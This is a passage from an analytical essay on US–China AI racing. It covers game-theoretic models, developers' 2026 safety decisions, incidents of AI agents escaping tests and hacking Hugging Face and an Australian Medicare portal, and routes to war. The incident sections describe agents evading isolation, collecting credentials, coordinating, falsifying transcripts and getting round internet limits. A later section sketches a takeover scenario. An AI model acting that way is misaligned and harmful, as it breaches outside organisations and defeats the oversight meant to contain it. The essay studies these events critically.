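These figures depend on invented growth rates, so they are not estimates for real laboratories. A more robust finding is that a small amount of secrecy is enough to ruin cooperation when the danger is only slightly greater than the gain from racing. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make developers more secretive. If they are right, that secrecy would make the race harder to stop.

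This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they don't know each other's capabilities. A team that makes only one decision can use information about a close rival only to choose how much risk to take. If it can keep responding, it can also punish a rival that cheats, and the threat of punishment deters both sides from cheating. Publishing benchmark scores without any agreement resembles the first case, while inspecting a rival under an agreement resembles the second. Two governments that learn more about each other's models could therefore become more reckless unless they have agreed how each will respond to what it learns.

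### The self-interest case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is so dangerous that even a selfish state should avoid it. The paper accepts its opponents' premises that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put survival first. It then describes three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win.

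The first danger is an attack by a rival that would rather fight than be dominated. A state can avoid this only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can keep an enormous project secret, or if its rivals think they can win the race themselves. None of these conditions is reassuring. Rivals that don't understand the stakes would contradict the assumption that states are well informed, and if rivals think they can win, the state's own victory is far from certain.

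If the project survives, the state must keep control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up. They argue that such fast growth is also when control is hardest in theory. They don't estimate how likely the state is to lose control.

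"The Manhattan Trap" argues that whoever controls a superintelligent AI could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end it at home. The paper concludes that the two states face a "trust dilemma", structured like a stag hunt, in which each does best if both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. A way to verify restraint would therefore let both avoid the race.

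This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive, but it is weaker against ordinary competition. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and most of what the United States and China have done so far fits that description.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety research less effective. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models lasts half as long, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it. Many of their methods also help only if the developer can stop. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if the firm will release the model anyway.

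Advocates of faster AI development respond that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this argument has some merit, but better models can't speed up legislation, treaty negotiations or public debate as much as they can speed up technical research. The argument is strongest for technical problems and weakest for misuse and war, where prevention depends more on institutions.

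Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before pausing became the selfish choice. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost *C* of a catastrophe against it. Two other numbers matter: the winner's advantage *W*, which is 1 if the winner takes everything, and the uncertainty *σ* about whether more capability will actually decide the race. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

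| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Under the assumptions in the top row, two states both race if they put the cost below 1.6 and both pause if they put it above 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. A smaller prize or more uncertainty lowers the cost at which pausing becomes attractive.

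A state with a clear lead has less need to race. In this model, racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead can pause and still have a 62% chance of winning against a rival that races. If both states rate the harm of catastrophe at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", which is worrying for a country that hopes to set a good example by pausing.

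The paper's term "moratorium" is somewhat misleading, since a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win. The model is closer to a comparison of slow, safe development with fast, risky development than to a test of whether states would accept a ban. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, the earlier one with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and the one with Rendall, so the three shouldn't count as independent judgements.

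A government might accept this reasoning and race anyway because it doubts the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reduces the decision to a comparison between the advantage of being first and the perceived risk of hurrying. If the advantage looks larger, states are more likely to accelerate. If the risk looks larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes cumulative existential and systemic risks. Readers of the online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* can enter their own probability of doom, but none of these models can be used to determine what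 that probability is.

Distrust is the other obstacle to a pause, and it is a bigger one when governments are less worried about AI. For two equal states under the assumptions in the top row of the last table, a government that rates the harm of a catastrophe at 4 should pause if it sees at least a 31% chance that its rival will too. If it rates the harm at 2, that chance must be at least 79%. Washington and Beijing are probably both only mildly worried, so each would need a great deal of trust in the other before pausing.

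Serious worry about AI isn't enough to slow the race if each side keeps it to itself. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until coordination rests on "common knowledge" of the dangers, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic subject, which gave the Americans little reason to think that Beijing shared their fears, whatever it thought in private.

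### What AI companies did in 2026

The companies' behavior is a rough test of these models, which differ on when a developer will slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer never slows down on its own. In a stag hunt, it slows down if it expects others to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading developer slows down alone if the hazard is high enough.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, much as the models predict. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't reduce the danger at all by slowing down, because the rival still pushes the frontier forward, but a leader that slows down buys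 some time. Anthropic's new condition follows the same logic, and it shows competition weakening a safety commitment even at a company that had emphasized it.

In the summer, two companies paused some of their work after security incidents, which fits less well with the idea that competition can make AI less safe. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and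 security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither company waited for the other to agree, so racing can't have been the best choice for them at every moment. Perhaps the incidents made the hazard look much higher, and the companies stopped until their safeguards caught up. But the pauses were short and covered only some of the work, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting its hold. A simpler explanation is that a company whose software breaks into other firms faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, even if its rivals carry on. The models include only a disaster that everyone shares, so they can't show whether the companies stopped out of fear of a catastrophe or to limit the damage to themselves.

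OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

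The shelved release is the clearest evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. OpenAI gave up a new product while Anthropic and Google were announcing theirs. But customers may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and to that extent safety and profit favor the same decision. The theoretical models leave out this possibility because they treat caution only as a loss of speed. If a company keeps using and improving an unreleased model internally, the gap between what it has and what its rivals can see grows, which Fudenberg and Koh find makes pacing harder to sustain.

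Many people inside the industry say they would prefer a slower pace if others slowed down too. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July with the signatures of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

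This is weak evidence for a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down and would gladly sign an appeal for everyone to do so. Some critics suspect another motive and warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition. The evaluators are better evidence than the endorsements, because the companies give up some secrecy by having them. Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators as a way to shorten or remove the lag before rivals see a firm's progress. If the evaluators' findings reach competitors quickly, each company can slow down with less fear that a rival is secretly racing ahead.

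The promises cover two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has slowed its developers in return for the other doing the same, so the models' predictions about states remain untested. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated their pace perfectly, each would have to judge what a Chinese laboratory was doing without an evaluator inside it.

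## Whether the harm would be global

Careless AI development in one country threatens the rest of the world only if the harm can spread beyond that country. It is easy to overestimate how far harm spreads, because almost anything on the internet crosses borders. The scope of a catastrophe depends on how many people suffer serious harm, and an incident can reach many countries while harming almost nobody, as when a fraudulent email arrives in a hundred countries but nobody loses money to it.

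An AI system built in one country can harm people elsewhere if it exceeds its authorised limits, if a state or group misuses it, or if it spreads to new users after its developer publishes it or someone steals it. Most of the well-documented incidents of 2026 involved systems that exceeded their limits.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a task alone, had to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers, without the full safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets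 for other developers.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so many that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into its own systems from the investigation.

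Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon found a shortcut to the required proof, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they got the proof. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack was pointless in either case.

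The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face's later reconstruction found the agents had reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently related to hacking tests. But the agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, and an attacker who wanted to destroy data could have used that access to do far more damage.

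### Other break-ins

A hack in Australia is a clearer case of harm crossing a border. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses released government documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

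The agent had read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. By comparison, a 2024 attack on the Australian prescription service MediSecure exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Medicare case is worrying mainly because it went largely unnoticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

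Other developers have had similar failures. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left a test environment and reached an outside organisation, all disclosed by the developers. The evidence about Google is weaker. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the small Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May.

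The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has produced one of the few figures that include the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. According to Cross, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the Institute's 122 test runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The result applies to the Institute's test conditions and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

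Instructions can make such behaviour more likely. In October the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the problem set. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and reconnected to it. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

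Chinese models show similar tendencies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British government environment for cyber tests, although it apparently didn't break into anyone's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents built on Chinese models have deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures. Most known break-ins involve American firms' models, but those firms have also disclosed more, so the public record is not reliable evidence of which country's systems are safer.

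The record is also incomplete. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public. Inc. Russia, a business news site, says the state also alleges that some intrusions reached employees' personal data. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents may not all have been successful attacks. The known damage was limited, but the full extent may turn out to be larger.

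### Misuse and the biological evidence

People who want to do harm can use the same abilities. OpenAI expects attackers with AI to work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than human attackers could alone. A cyberattack can spread worldwide in hours, but its victims can usually disconnect machines, repair the flaw and restore their data. An engineered disease would be harder to contain because it spreads from person to person without further help from its maker. A biological attack is therefore the most plausible way for a small group to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

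*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, provides the best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. AI made no significant difference on the main measure, the share of people who completed the core series, which was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, or about four people against five.

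So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis of the combined results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times (a large benefit). Still, the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

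The trial is much weaker evidence about current risk, because the models it tested were well over a year old by December 2026 and no comparable trial seems to have tested their successors. The participants were also beginners, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one difficult step. The trial therefore gives developers little reason to remove the biological safeguards they added in 2025.

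### Release and theft

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Kimi K3's weights are published. OpenAI warned in August that many models from other developers, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July. If open models trail the frontier by three to six months, as Mozilla estimates, a model comparable to the one behind the Hugging Face attack could be available to download in early 2027, or somewhat later because OpenAI's model was unreleased.

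Published models also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. The model helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If China had prohibited the release of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would not have had that help.

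Theft spreads a model in the same way. OpenAI reported that, in the July incident, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, though it did not mention any stolen weights. It later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. If agents that were trying to pass a test could get that far, a foreign intelligence service might get further, especially with AI agents of its own.

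### Which rules would have helped

Most of these incidents had causes that the organisation running the agents could have removed by itself.

| Incident | What would probably have prevented it | Was a US–China rule needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Monitoring the test and acting on earlier warnings | No |
| Medicare portal, June | Normal safeguards on the agent and a better-protected server | No |
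| Test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Properly isolated tests | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's 10 runs | Properly isolated tests | No |
| Trajectory Labs, October | An isolated copy of the website and instructions that let agents stop | No |

The case for ordinary care is strongest for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test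 environments.

These estimates somewhat overstate the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, since the company improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, which supports their view. California alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

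Domestic rules could require the care that OpenAI failed to take. California's existing law on frontier developers did not prevent the July attack, and the state's lawsuit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition claims. A rule requiring monitors and isolation during dangerous tests would have been more useful. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Mandatory reporting might have shortened the delay in the Medicare case. The planned incident channel between the United States and China would not have helped, because the affected government was Australia's.

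Shared rules could still matter indirectly. A US government that fears falling behind China may refuse to impose strict rules at home, and a mutual commitment would weaken that excuse. However, OpenAI doesn't attribute the missing monitors to competition in its account, so none of these incidents is evidence that an international race led anyone to relax safeguards.

The case for shared rules is stronger when developers publish their models' weights. If the United States stopped its firms from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, people everywhere could still download Chinese ones, and the reverse would be true if only China acted. Either country would lose much of the benefit by acting alone. Domestic rules can more easily control misuse of models that stay on their developers' computers, since the developer can monitor users and cut them off.

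### The argument for a global loss of control

The July agents caused trouble for companies, whereas Rendall and colleagues are concerned with superintelligent systems that people could no longer stop. Such a system could copy itself to other computers, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical infrastructure to gain bargaining power. It could also offer its code to a government that had little to lose. Rendall and colleagues illustrate how it could do harm without malice by quoting Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam. National borders would not contain the system, so one country's carelessness would put even careful countries at risk.

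If such a system took control, the harm would therefore be global almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether this could happen. Some steps of the argument have evidence from 2026, while others still depend on reasoning about systems that do not exist.

| Step in the argument | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems act against their developers' intentions | Observed repeatedly |
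| They cooperate and conceal what they do | Observed in July; about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications |
| They seek access that would be useful for many purposes | Partly observed; some agents collected credentials and access for the group |
| They keep running when people try to stop them | Not observed in these incidents |
| They far exceed human ability in nearly every field | Extrapolation from current progress |
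| Nobody anywhere can regain control | Argument only |

One serious doubt is about how quickly AI systems would become more capable. The argument is most alarming if they improve their successors so quickly that people have no time to react. Rendall and colleagues cite David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as one of the strongest replies. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that research tends to become harder as the easier discoveries run out, and that one slow step can hold back the rest. For example, a new chip design still requires a factory. If growth is gradual, developers will probably see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems first and have a chance to correct it.

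It would also be difficult for an AI to survive outside its developer's control. Rendall and colleagues compare a fleeing AI to a computer virus, but a virus is small enough to run on almost any machine, while a frontier model needs many advanced chips. Most of these chips are in data centres whose owners would notice the cost. For now, this means people could look for the system there and switch off the chips it was using. This obstacle may shrink as algorithms improve, and a system could steal or buy computing power.

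The behaviour of the July agents can support either side. They got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. They were disorganised and pursuing a test score, which is very different from an AI with a lasting plan to take power. But being in a group also made agents less restrained. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, then continued when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board.

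The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the risk, but it is no reason to think the risk is high. Expert opinion is only slightly more helpful. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but they were estimating whether it would emerge, not whether it would defeat every attempt to control it.

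The Federation of American Scientists describes three expectations about AI that explain much of this disagreement. People who think AI is overhyped worry about fraud and premature use. Others expect it to be powerful but manageable, like electricity, and worry mainly about fragile systems and about more people gaining dangerous abilities. A third group expects increasingly autonomous systems that could escape human control. A global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, is possible on the second view too, so the argument that the harm could be global does not depend entirely on superintelligence.

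More incidents might not settle the question. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Hugging Face detected the attack from unusual activity on its systems, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents after an alert about unusual use of credentials. Investigators could work out what the agents had been trying to do because the agents had left thousands of messages and written out their reasoning. If later systems become better at hiding what they do, a year with no detected incidents could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that they can no longer detect it.

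## Whether the danger spreads into war and other crises

A claim that harm will cascade from one domain into another needs a mechanism that links the two, a trigger that could realistically set it off, and a reason the second domain can't absorb the shock. These requirements matter because it is easy to tell a story in which an AI failure ends in war.

On 6 May 2010, one very large automated sale triggered a "flash crash", in which American share prices collapsed within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The damage went little further. A Chicago exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, prices steadied, and most shares recovered that afternoon.

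An AI race could plausibly cause a war between the United States and China in several ways. It is much less certain that either government would let any of them lead to war, because both have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to avoid a war in which they might use them.

### Less time to decide

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes an extreme case, a "flash war", in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other and do serious damage before anyone understood what was happening. The Chicago exchange could stop the flash crash because every trader depended on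 it, but nobody can suspend a battle between two armies that way. Brundage doubts that existing hotlines would be fast enough.

The stakes are highest if AI takes part in nuclear decisions. The United States and China have said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but other nuclear powers may not do the same. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar. Even when a human makes the final decision, that person can rely too heavily on a system that an enemy has manipulated. Rendall and colleagues also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials avoided. They concede, however, that delegating to AI could make some decisions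 more rational.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the same collection, is more skeptical. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. That evidence comes from wars in which people had time to choose, so it can't rule out a flash war. But it suggests that a clash between drones at sea would become a general war only if leaders chose to keep fighting or had already handed that choice to a machine. Automating the decision to escalate is therefore more dangerous than automating the weapons at the front.

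### Not knowing who is stronger

Because rivals can't measure each other's AI capabilities, both may expect to win a war. If each government puts its own chance of victory at 60%, at least one is wrong, but neither sees much reason to back down. Rendall and colleagues add that a hidden cyberattack could make this worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its forces.

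James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. A government that suspects intruders in its systems can't be confident that any complicated operation will work, so it has a reason not to start one. He thinks this could slightly favor peace if both sides are about equally good at hacking. The two arguments are compatible, because intrusions encourage overconfidence when they go undetected and caution when they are suspected.

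Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make war less likely, because she sees ambiguity as the main danger. Until AGI arrives, she argues, governments have to guess what their rivals can do and where their limits lie, and the longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to guess wrong. There is plenty of ambiguity now. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff based partly on interviews with security experts, quotes the retired general Jack Shanahan on leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

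Kreps also expects AGI to help. It could model how a blockade would affect an economy, or how a rival would interpret a troop movement. If several governments used similar models and shared testing methods, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. Outsiders could follow progress through published evaluations, counts of computing power and data centres' energy use.

Kreps makes a good argument against slow and secret development, but a weak one for racing. She assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, while Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy. She accepts that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its work can lose out to one that doesn't. Her historical comparison also fits her conclusion poorly. She dates the most uncertain part of the nuclear age from 1945 to 1962, but the United States had the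 bomb throughout that period and the Soviet Union had it from 1949. The ambiguity therefore continued after the technology arrived, and it took years of crises, and later satellites and agreements, to reduce it.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. A state that could find and destroy all its rival's weapons, or shoot down any missiles launched in response, would no longer have to fear retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might make this possible by locating mobile missile launchers, making a near-perfect missile shield feasible, or creating a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide.

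Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment about submarines to show how quickly this could happen. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans to buy twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one entered service, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life. Pruet and colleagues don't predict a tenfold acceleration.

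Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. To disarm a well-prepared opponent, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

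0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Raising the chance of destroying each target to 99.9% still leaves about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. AI could improve the attacker's odds if one discovery exposed every submarine at once, because the strikes would then no longer succeed or fail independently. But the attacker would still have to trust an untested estimate. If the true chance were 90% per target, destroying them all would be almost impossible.

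The defender can also respond by adding decoys, keeping more aircraft in the air or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It can move submarines into large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships. If the attacker's missile defence became perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country by sea or hide them there in advance. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. These responses would preserve deterrence, but some would be very dangerous, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring new risks.

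Much therefore depends on whether the defender can adapt before the attacker can use a discovery. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design requires factories, training and thousands of decisions, which would slow the attacker and might reveal its plans. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, saying that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Fearon argues convincingly against a confident first strike, but his argument doesn't rule out a strike by a government that fears it is about to lose its own weapons. He considers such mutual fear during a crisis more likely than a planned attack.

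Even if deterrence survives, war remains possible. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if its army is weaker. An AI race could make these conflicts more dangerous by making victory more valuable. American leaders who see falling behind China as the worst outcome would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war, even if they are mistaken and an AI lead gives no decisive military advantage.

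### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. The prospect of a rival with superintelligence could give a state that motive. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

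The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, who cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief could make governments less likely to attack, but also careless about safety.

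How far this protection extends depends on a rough comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the rival would gain a decisive lead if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *w* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If a government thinks domination by its rival would be as bad as nuclear war, it gains from attacking only when

*s* × *q* > *w*

Suppose *s* is 50%. A government that puts *q* at 5% should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 2.5%, and no sensible adviser would promise that. If the rival's AI had visibly begun to improve itself rapidly, the government might raise *q* to 80%, and the acceptable risk of nuclear war would rise to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why restraint could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues also think a clear sign of an "intelligence explosion" would make leaders much more willing to risk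 nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

Mueller points out that a motive for attack leads to war only if deterrence also fails. China might prefer to let American firms pay to reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. Attacking those firms would destroy what it hoped to learn from. The leading state could also attack to keep others from catching up. On balance, Mueller is not very worried. In 2025 he, Burdette and two colleagues wrote "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

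Competition over AI could therefore lead to preventive war, but there is no trigger for one yet. War would become much more likely if leaders came to believe both that a rival was close to a decisive lead and that an attack could stop it.

### Taiwan

War over Taiwan is a more immediate danger because the island's dispute with Beijing doesn't depend on AI. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

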